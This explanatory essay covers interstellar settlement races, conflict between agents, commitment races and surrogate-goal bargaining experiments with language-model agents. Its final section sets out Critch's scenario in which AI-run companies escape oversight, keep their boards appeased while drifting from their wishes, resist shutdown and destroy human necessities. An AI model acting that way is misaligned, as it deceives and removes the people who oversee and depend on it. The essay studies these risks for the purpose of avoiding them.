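A probe that must stop itself takes more energy to launch, because it also has to carry fuel for braking. A formula in Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) implies that even a perfect rocket must leave with about 14 times the mass of its payload at 0.99 of light speed, and about 45 times at 0.999. With that fuel included, launching the same payload takes about 11 times as much energy at the higher speed.

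In an online exchange in 2026, some people thought this physics strengthened Hanson's case, because rivals would have to burn more and more resources to outpace each other, while others thought it weakened the case, because ships already very close to light speed save hardly any time by going faster. Which side is right depends on how much the saved time matters. Saving 9,100 years in a million hardly matters to a civilisation alone in the universe, but it can decide the outcome of a race, since a rival who lands a year earlier gets the star. Relativity means that each attempt to overtake requires more resources, but it doesn't remove the reason to try, so something else has to limit the waste.

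### Racing once instead of many times

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that colonists could launch probes from the solar system directly to every galaxy they can reach, instead of hopping from star to star. The self-copying payload might weigh only 30 grams, though one version of the probe weighs 15 tonnes at launch because of the fusion rocket that slows it down. At 80% of light speed, such probes could reach about 760 million galaxies, and sending two to each would probably be enough for at least one to survive collisions with dust.

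To power the launches, machines would dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Each batch of collectors would supply energy for mining the next, so the job would take about 31 years. If the collectors captured a third of the sun's output and the launchers wasted half of that, sending all the fusion probes would take six hours. With a very conservative payload of 500 tonnes, it would take 11,400 years, which is still short by cosmic standards. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly estimates that a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed needs only 12.5 gigawatt-hours, a few hours' output from a square kilometre of solar collectors in space.

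This matters for Hanson's model because selection takes many generations. Once a probe reaches a galaxy, its descendants can launch directly to nearly every star there, so two or three generations are enough to settle it. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that colonists would have little opportunity to evolve towards wasteful haste.

Direct launches also limit how much a race can waste. Racers at home can burn at most one solar system in competing for hundreds of millions of galaxies. If the first colony in each galaxy burned its entire star system in a race for the rest of that galaxy, the loss would be one system out of perhaps hundreds of billions. The waste becomes large only if colonies keep racing and burn much of what they own at each stop.

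There are reasons why they might. Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about intergalactic dust as one of the weakest parts of the design. If there were ten times as much large dust, it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. Stopping for resources can also win a race. Sandberg imagines a group with 80% of a solar system's resources that flies 200 light-years at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group, limited to 0.55 of light speed, would need 361 years. But it can arrive after 214 years if it first settles nearby systems and pools their resources for one fast launch. The richer group could have prevented this by taking the nearby systems itself, which would have meant another race.

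Having few generations also doesn't remove the motive to race, because two groups launching from the same solar system can compete without any evolution. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that even civilisations content to leave the universe empty would grab it first, in case others used it against them. Their argument gives much stronger reason to doubt that a race would waste most of the universe than to doubt that a race would happen.

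### When every racer reaches the speed limit

At very high speeds, a grain of dust hits a probe with the energy of a bomb, and the thin gas between the stars irradiates it. Sandberg expects this to become a problem for probes made of ordinary matter once the Lorentz factor γ reaches a few units. Shielding helps, but at some point extra energy no longer gives the probe more usable speed.

Below that limit, an early launch isn't much of an advantage on a long route. A probe that leaves d years later still arrives first if

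L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d,

where L is the distance, v₁ is the speed of the early probe and v₂ that of the late one. Over a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by a billionth of light speed. Over shorter distances relativity reduces the value of waiting. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers travellers whose available energy grows steadily. For stars more than about ten light-years away, it is best to leave once probes can reach 40% of light speed, rather than the 46% that a calculation without relativity gives. If everyone can reach the same maximum speed, though, a late starter never catches up, and the contest is over who launches first.

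Sandberg points out that rivals whose probes already travel at the speed limit might send huge numbers of them as "lottery tickets", hoping that one of theirs gets through first. In principle, this could use up any amount of resources.

A toy model from the 2026 exchange shows how bad it could get. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they spend a and b, the first player ends up with

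(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

Each does best by spending 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each, a quarter less than the 1 each they would have had if they had agreed to split it without racing.

This result depends on the prize being about as large as what the players already have. If they were competing for a thousand galaxies, each would spend its entire half, but together they would lose only one galaxy out of 1,001. Repeated races between neighbours of similar size are much more wasteful than a single race for a huge prize.

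How much a race would waste also depends on how quickly the racers can use up a star. A sun-like star shines for about ten billion years, so racers who took all its light for a thousand years would use a ten-millionth of the total. They could do far more damage if they could turn the star's mass directly into energy. One participant in the exchange, who had spent some time on the question, put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources at roughly 30%, and thought there were no strong arguments either way. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) likewise calls the amount of waste "pretty unclear", which seems right while nobody knows how fast a star can be harvested.

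### Holding a star after reaching it

Whoever reaches a star first also has to keep it. Space is defence dominant if holding a resource takes much less effort than seizing it by force. Hanson assumes it is, because an invader must carry its forces between stars while the defender can draw on an entire oasis. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader who only wanted the resources would use up more than it gained.

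These arguments are weaker against an attacker who wants to destroy. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might require few resources, and that the most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be too big to dodge them. Some disasters could also spread from one star system to all the others. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of space that would destroy everything in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Strong local defences wouldn't stop the bubble, and someone reckless in a single system could start it.

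Defence dominance doesn't stop the race and probably intensifies it, because if the first to arrive can hold a star for billions of years, arriving second is worth almost nothing. Defence dominance also makes an agreement more valuable, since settlers who divided up the stars beforehand could each expect to keep their share without fighting.

*Governments might prefer bringing resources back* argues that no government in the solar system could rule colonies beyond the nearest few stars for long, so governments might prefer having resources shipped home to founding settlements they can't control. This might reduce the incentive to race, but it wouldn't discourage people who simply want more settlements that share their values.

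### Rules that leave with the first probe

An agreement to divide space would have to come early. Hanson argues that while the economy near Earth is growing and innovating quickly, richer and more advanced latecomers can overrun anyone who breaks away, but once growth slows, colonists at the frontier can outrun both threats and rewards. Sandberg doubts that settlement needs to waste much, but warns of major losses if people lose contact before agreeing on good ground rules. He cites an estimate that using resources too early, instead of saving them for the far future, could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

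Forethought proposes that every probe carry an enforcer, a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman" that would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would protect property rights, enforce limits on racing, and prevent any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman. It could also enforce contracts and perhaps collect taxes, which would solve the galaxy owners' problem of funding consensium. Within these rules, each colony could govern itself as it liked.

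The nightwatchmen must be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win the race, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up. So every power able to launch such a probe must agree, or some authority must be able to stop those that don't. The result would be close to a singleton, even though most decisions would be made locally.

Forethought accepts that this is dangerous. A bad rule could last forever, and a flaw in the nightwatchmen could put every colony at risk at once. Using different designs would reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but each new design adds a chance that one will fail and let its colony go rogue. The surveillance might have to cover every large factory in a star system. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

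Present law covers little of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over celestial bodies but doesn't mention private property, according to the Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City on the Moon?* The institute, which campaigns for space settlement, thinks the gap will soon matter because SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it would prioritize building a city on the Moon. Zitelmann's *Space Squatters Will Open the Final Frontier* (2026) points to the squatters of the American West, who settled land before they had legal title, and notes that space has no indigenous population to dispossess.

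Ownership by first possession might encourage investment on the Moon, where governments are close enough to settle disputes, but among the stars the same rule starts Hanson's race. A division agreed in advance would remove much of the reason to hurry, but only if people expected it to last. Even a contributor to *On owning galaxies* who defends taking such ownership seriously grants that property rights may not survive advanced AI.

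*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists the governance of deep space as something to work on now, partly because of the resources within our solar system. It recommends that major new institutions have rules that expire unless their members renew them. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join, and permanent ones took effect about nine years later. Temporary rules could work the same way for mining the Moon or the asteroids, where later governments can still change them. They are much less suited to interstellar probes, because it may be impossible to call the probes back when the rules change.

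## Rivals who prefer to race and rivals who make threats

Settlers who race to claim space waste resources that all of them would rather keep, so they could all gain by agreeing in advance how to divide it. But an agent that values the race for its own sake has no reason to accept any such deal. Other agents do want a deal, but each may demand so much that no deal can satisfy them all. Each may also back its demand with a threat, and carry out the threat when the demand isn't met.

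### Races that someone wants to run

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. One is competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Examples are Hanson's race for the stars and an arms race in which both sides would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Nobody wants the waste, so the remedy is to coordinate, for instance by making promises that the others can trust. Carlsmith grants that this is hard to do, but he is optimistic about avoiding many such races.

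Competition may also favour bad values over good ones, even when nobody wastes anything by their own standards. Coordination helps much less with this problem, because the winning side likes the way things are going.

Whether good values have such a handicap depends on an assumption that Christiano (2019) made for the sake of argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins about as much influence. Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources, defend them and strike bargains in the same way, and they differ only in whether they eventually make happy lives or paperclips.

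Under the assumption, a group keeps roughly the share of resources it starts with, so people with good values who start with 10% of the world's resources should end up with about 10%. This can hold even if humans work less well than machines, as Carlsmith expects, because people could have AIs compete on their behalf, just as parents can hire a guard to protect their children. But if making AIs reliably pursue their owners' values takes substantial resources, owners who do it will fall behind rivals who don't. Carlsmith sets this problem aside to ask whether the values themselves could put the people who hold them at a disadvantage.

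His main example is an agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning a galaxy would get its owner to the next one 1% faster, the paperclip AI would hesitate, because it wants to turn galaxies into paperclips, but the locust would burn the galaxy at once. The utilitarian and the paperclip AI could agree to leave their galaxies intact, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn them. It would also refuse to limit weapons if it liked building them.

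How firmly a locust would refuse depends on what it wants. An agent that wanted to control as much as possible in the long run would lose by fighting and might accept a border, but one that wants to consume as fast as possible, whatever is left afterwards, has little to gain from a border. Carlsmith admits that it is a bit of a cheat to choose an opponent that values the thing others want to negotiate away. The process that produces future competitors may never produce this one. But he also sees a steady pressure toward such opponents, because agents that come to value power or growth for its own sake may do better than agents that value it only as a means.

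### Other handicaps

Good values could be at a disadvantage even without any locusts. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies to choose from. The most competitive way to run an economy might involve suffering or tyranny, which only some competitors would mind. People who want to protect frail biological humans have a weak point that others can attack. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can skip the work of making sure they do. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion. Carlsmith warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal democracies over the past century, because that period covers only a small sample of possible political systems.

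Caution may also put a group at a disadvantage, because a group that stops to think about what it wants may launch its probes later than a reckless one. This can be true even if the reckless group would regret its choice on reflection.

The researcher Wei Dai raised a related doubt in reply to Christiano, which was that humans make mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, and an AI that defers to their wishes may repeat these mistakes when it competes. Dai also thought that strategy stealing was better treated as a goal than as an assumption. Christiano agreed that the name did not suit the research goal, and added that people might also fail by giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

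A bad agent could also have some of these handicaps, such as scruples or something fragile to protect. So the list shows that good values could lose to some possible competitor, but not that they would lose to most of them.

### Can good civilisations keep up?

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that pure expanders would have almost no advantage in settling space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He reasoned that the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then turn to what they value.

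The only extra thing the Eudaimonians' probes have to carry is an instruction to do this later. Every probe already needs an AI, star charts and a large store of technical knowledge, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might add a billionth to that. Since data storage is only a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman suggests the probe might travel a trillionth slower. By the time the Locusts had covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is about four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Meteorite strikes and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference.

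The conclusion depends on these figures, which are guesses. If the penalty were a million times larger, the lag would be 10,000 light-years, and the Locusts would win the distant galaxies that both were aiming for. The conclusion also depends on the expansion of the universe, which puts all but the nearest few billion light-years or so out of reach. Without that limit, even a penalty of one part in a trillion would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals and take nearly everything.

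Hanson replied that the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a human who has it. Digital instructions are also much easier to protect from mutation than genes, since probes can compare copies and correct errors.

The Eudaimonians would still lose resources by keeping up with the Locusts. As long as burning a star system wins more territory than it loses, they have to burn star systems too. They can stop as the universe fills up, because faster probes are useless when there is nowhere left to send them. Even if neither side wasted anything, an even split would leave half the universe to the Locusts, which could make the outcome half as good as if the Eudaimonians were alone.

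Shulman's argument is more convincing about being outrun than about being attacked. If space favours defence, the Eudaimonians can keep what they reach. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought this was about 80% likely, so that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The same commenter put the chance that agents could trigger something like vacuum decay at about 40%, and treated this as a separate danger. A world can therefore tolerate many locusts if defence is easy and each takes only its own share, but even one is too many if it can destroy everything and wants to.

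### The price of stopping locusts

Since an agreement won't restrain a locust, Carlsmith thinks that in the best futures other agents would have to restrain it or prevent it from arising. They could ban the creation of agents with such values. They could also limit space settlement, reproduction, technological progress or the build-up of weapons, so that no such agent could grow strong enough to threaten the rest.

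Carlsmith finds these remedies frightening, and compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. Whoever enforced the limits would need great foresight and control over everyone else. People who call for such an authority tend to imagine the version they would like, but they may get one that is totalitarian, or one that is incompetent and suppresses anything better than itself. Even a well-meaning authority could end exploration and learning.

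Someone at the talk suggested banning only locusts, which would need less control than limiting competition in general. But the first locusts probably won't be pure, so an authority would have to decide how much an agent may value growth for its own sake, and some people think existing economic forces already push agents towards this. Restraint at home could also leave a civilisation weaker if it later met locusts from elsewhere. Carlsmith guesses we are alone in the part of the universe we can reach, in which case this weakness wouldn't matter.

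A world of locusts might also contain a lot of consciousness. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, which probably takes great intelligence, and they would be conscious if any sufficiently intelligent and self-reflective mind is. Carlsmith is more doubtful that competition would preserve pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak. He thinks nobody should simply allow unrestrained competition, because it could plausibly be very bad. This seems right, but it gives little guidance on how much control to accept.

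### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

Most rivals do not enjoy fighting, and there is normally some deal they would prefer to it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, as the locust does.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* imagines two states, Strongland and Weakville, and gives Strongland an 80% chance of winning a war. Suppose they both want 10 units of a resource, and each loses 1 unit by going to war, whether or not it wins. On average, war leaves Strongland with 7 units and Weakville with 1. Any split that gives Strongland between 7 and 9 units is at least as good for both states as war.

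Now suppose Weakville can't tell how strong its rival is. Strongland is equally likely to have an 80% chance of winning a war, in which case it will accept 7, or a 50% chance, in which case it will accept 4. If Weakville offers 7, it avoids war and keeps 3. If it offers 4, half the time it keeps 6, and half the time it faces a war that leaves it with 1, for an average of 3.5. Weakville does better on average by offering 4, so war breaks out half the time, even though an offer of 7 would always have prevented it.

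Strongland could try to prevent this by revealing its strength. But a weak Strongland would also claim to be strong, since this could get it 7 instead of 4, so Weakville has little reason to believe the claim. Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't explain war between rational states, because they could share what they know if neither had a reason to mislead the other.

Fearon's other main explanation is that a state may be unable to make a promise that binds it later. Suppose Weakville will have powerful AI next year, which will cut Strongland's chance of winning from 80% to 20%. Weakville would give up 7 units to avoid an attack today, but next year it could demand most of them back, leaving Strongland with at most 3. Strongland may therefore attack now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* finds both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially this one, in the period before one state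 develops superintelligence.

Fearon finds a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, less convincing. Even when a prize seems indivisible, such as a throne that two princes want, the winner can usually compensate the loser with something else.

### Demanding seven units out of ten

Advanced AI might make promises much easier to trust. For example, an AI could hand a task to another AI whose instructions others can inspect. This would help with Fearon's second problem, but it would also make it easier to commit to a demand that can't be withdrawn.

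Suppose two groups have to divide 10 units. Each can stay flexible or commit in advance to demanding at least 7 and punishing the other if it refuses. Two flexible groups take 5 each. If only one commits, the other does best to give in and take 3. If both commit, no deal is possible because their demands add up to 14, and each carries out its threat, which leaves both with −5.

| A group's payoff | The other stays flexible | The other commits to 7 |
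|---|---|---|
| It stays flexible | 5 | 3 |
| It commits to 7 | 7 | −5 |

A group that commits first, and lets the other see it, is sure to get 7. If neither can see what the other is doing, committing is worthwhile for a group whenever it thinks the other has less than a 20% chance of committing. In one equilibrium, each commits with a probability of 20%, so they carry out their threats 4% of the time and get 4.6 each on average. But if each mistakenly thinks the other has a 10% chance of committing, both will commit and clash.

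Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It affects agents that consider only the consequences of their choices, not how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten a victim who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to a threat it believes. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other. An agent that commits before it knows its rival's demands can't be swayed by them, so each has a reason to commit early, when it has thought less and is more likely to make a mistake.

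Agents can end up in conflict even if they only mean to resist bullying. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 10 units, and the first AI can use at most 5 while the second can use all 10. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 3.3 and the second about 6.7. If each insists on the share its own standard gives it, they demand about 11.7 units in total, and each regards the other as the bully.

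One objection is that clever agents would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that they would also see the advantage of committing before their rivals, and so might commit before they were clever enough. Another objection is that humans seldom carry out extreme threats. But an AI might bind itself by changing its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. It might care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem.

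*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could protect itself by making its commitments before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

A simpler idea is for each side to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other's. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, explains why this may fail. An agent known to back down encourages its rival to demand more, so an agent may prefer a commitment it can't withdraw. In the Center's example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. Each can check the other's commitment only after a delay, when it is too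 late to withdraw its own.

### Moral trade and threats against what others value

Threats become especially worrying when agents care about how other people or animals fare, because rivals can then threaten to harm those people or animals. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought weigh this danger against the gains from moral trade in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025).

Agents with different values can often gain a lot from trade even when there is no good that they all want. If most people favour a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it cared about. Groups can also trade because they prefer different places or differ in how patient they are or how much risk they will accept.

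Trade helps groups less when they want as much of their own good as possible and can't combine it with anyone else's. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem to grow as people become rich enough to satisfy their other wants.

In one example of a threat, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. In a trade, neither side has to wish the other didn't exist.

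Even rare threats could do great damage if bad things count for more than good ones. Suppose 99% of resources produce good things and 1% go into threats that agents carry out. If each unit spent on a threat does 200 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the total is 99 − 200 = −101. On moral views that put separate limits on how much good and bad things can count, a large enough future might reach both limits, and it would be worth nothing overall if they were equal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly great future is likely, even if agents carry out a few threats, on views where value has an upper limit and good things easily make up for bad ones.

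Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out, because people with good values may be less willing to make them and could lose most of their resources to people who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that groups with different values would agree to the obvious solution, a legal ban, or that it would last. They admit they have not studied the problem closely. Little public research exists, partly because learning about such threats might encourage people to make them.

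In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary for Forethought, MacAskill calls moral trade the most likely route to a near-best future, but warns that threats could leave the future "worse than nothing". His best guess is that if humanity survives, the future's expected value will be 5–10% of what it could be. He says trade makes him more optimistic, at least when he sets aside the risk of extreme suffering. Setting that risk aside is a large omission, because someone like Alice would threaten to cause such suffering.

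### Giving threats a harmless target

One proposed safeguard, called a surrogate goal, is meant to make threats less harmful without preventing them. It is an extra goal that a person gives to their AI so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the person cares about. According to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

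*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob responds by having his AI care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way and at the same cost to herself. If the AI refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

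Alice has to believe that Bob's AI really cares about the surrogate goal. She also needs a reason to threaten that goal instead of making the original threat, because she will be indifferent between the two if the AI treats them alike. Bob could make his AI slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but he takes a risk if Alice ignores the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models could treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and tried four methods. The simplest was to explain the idea in the prompt. Another was to train the model on examples, for which they used an old model, GPT-3.5. The third used separate prompts to check the scenario for a surrogate threat, rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and respond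 to the rewritten version. The model therefore chose its response without seeing that the original threat was harmless, a fact that might have made it more likely to refuse. The fourth method added training for the rewriting step.

Training and the three-prompt method worked about equally well, and both did much better than a simple prompt. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects, since it changes a model's behaviour only when it finds a surrogate threat. The experiments show that developers can build the behaviour into an agent, but not that a real opponent would trust it.

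### Bargaining as if conflict were still costly

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Another is simulated conflict, in which agents that fail to reach a deal accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In both cases, agents are supposed to make the same demands as before.

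This last condition is essential. Suppose the two groups dividing 10 units find a way to limit the harm from a clash to the lost deal, so that each gets 0 instead of −5. If each still commits 20% of the time, their average payoff rises from 4.6 to 4.8. But because a clash is now less harmful, each has a reason to commit more often. In the new equilibrium, each commits 40% of the time, they clash 16% of the time, and each gets an average of 4.2, which is less than the 4.6 they got without the safeguard.

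The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger. One solution is for an agent to make the same demands whether or not its rival adopts the safeguard, but the rival has to be able to check this. Agents might also insist on different safeguards, which would recreate the bargaining problem.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) examines why agents can't simply agree on a fair split. Suppose two players in a game of Chicken can each dare or swerve, and each expects to dare while the other swerves. Both would see a coin toss to decide who gets to dare as a loss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead have the players choose between *tokens* for daring and swerving. Before choosing, the players bind themselves to act on the chosen tokens in a way that improves every outcome.

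| Choices (first player, second player) | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The tokens move every payoff halfway towards 5, so each player's incentives stay the same, and each should expect the other to choose as before. Whatever they expect, neither loses by using the tokens, and each gains unless it was already getting 5.

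The extra value comes from the second player conceding, which it would never normally do. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0. This is the largest total available, so the second player concedes and the two share the 8 through a payment. If the tokens are dare and swerve, for example, the first player pays 3 and they end up with 5 and 3. If both choose the dare token, they draw lots to decide whether they crash, with a chance of 5 in 12, or both swerve. This gives each an average of −2.

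In randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made such improvements much more common and larger than under earlier methods. The players could also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this can help in almost any game where one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. But all these methods require the players to make binding agreements before they play, so the methods are of little use to groups that have already committed to demanding 7.

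The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt safeguards of this kind without help, but worries that they or their developers might rule them out by mistake. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the theory, and its *Summer Update 2026* reports first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out such safeguards. Even a sensible safety rule could block them. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and if a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt one if it could no longer reach any humans.

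## An economy run by competing AI companies

Agents can lose what they value even if nobody makes threats or enjoys racing. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that are only trying to keep up with their competitors but end up making the Earth uninhabitable. Everyone stands to lose human control of the economy, and eventually human survival.

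### The production web

The story begins when software companies start selling an AI tool that helps manage a business. It reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find it can direct their staff without them. The tool spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, which puts them under strong pressure to automate too.

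The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals, and they begin to trade with one another. Some supply materials, buildings or power, while others use robots to make almost anything. They form what Critch calls a production web, a network that can keep running without input from outside companies. One company develops an AI engineer, which can improve the AI manager. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

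At this point people seem to be doing well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. This also protects the companies, since antitrust policy is based mainly on whether consumers benefit. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

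By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut down the companies' well-defended facilities, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

### Why removing one company changes little

Critch retells the story with different agents in the main roles. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up. Regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Governments then find that they can't shut down the web of companies without a civil war against it and everyone who depends on it.

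In the fastest version, which takes little more than a year, the companies are programs that trade in a digital currency. They give homeowners cars and yachts to head off regulation, and people never agree on how to stop them. Three of the companies later agree to divide the Earth into sectors to avoid a conflict.

Every version ends the same way because each contains the same competition to produce. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. For example, if one person wanders off while a group is walking to a restaurant, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but the group would still reach the restaurant if they swapped places with those at the back. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it.

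If a regulator closes the most reckless company in the production web, its customers will still want cheap goods, and whichever competitor takes them on will have the same reason to automate. A company that keeps people in charge out of principle loses business to one that doesn't. So the initial number of defectors matters little, because competition keeps producing new ones.

Keeping people involved may not help either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to detect attacks and promise to retaliate with everything they have. A false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. The result is the same if human officers make the final decision but have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

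Critch sees two ways to intervene. One is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, though nobody has worked out how much pressure would be tolerable. The real pressure may be weaker than in the story because, as one reader pointed out, large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation.

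### Where does the harm enter?

Christiano replied that the story leaves out a crucial step, because he couldn't see how shareholders would end up with nothing unless the AIs had stopped serving them. That would be an alignment failure, in which an AI pursues something other than what its owners want. An AI that does what its company's shareholders want will still automate, trade with other companies and produce as efficiently as it can. But it should also use some of its resources to secure the air and water the shareholders need, and an AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would warn its board.

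Critch answered that the harm comes from the boards' decisions. At first each board meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. They are in the same position as the ten agents whose contributions each added a little, since each board does better by skipping the meetings whatever the others do.

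Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. An AI with a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right has practically no chance of getting a million in a row right. Christiano was not persuaded. He considers an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants a central example of misalignment. He thinks an aligned AI could act quickly and still hand over the company's resources when shareholders asked for them.

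They also disagreed about how fast companies that ignore people would win. Christiano imagined an economy in which owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, but one owner reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the loss is just under a third, which strengthens his point.

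| Share of income reinvested | Part of the original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 99% (the average) | 100% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

The answer therefore depends on how much it costs to look after people. If looking after people took half of a company's income, competition would nearly wipe the company out. Christiano thinks the cost is very low, and it would be a shrinking share of a growing economy. Taxes also usually move far more than this from those who save a lot to those who save little.

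Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny but thought the danger came earlier. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares only about efficiency. The group gains influence too slowly to alarm anyone. Its culture pulls ahead, the other copies it, and people who care about other things lose control of both. Christiano asked why the efficient group would win in the first place, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest to gain influence. Critch answered that their easiest way to do so is often to copy or invest in the efficient group. This explains how such a group would spread once it was ahead, but not how it would get ahead.

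Shulman doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that a handful of powers could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die. These powers are few enough to bargain and, unlike a company board, each can compel the companies under its authority. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

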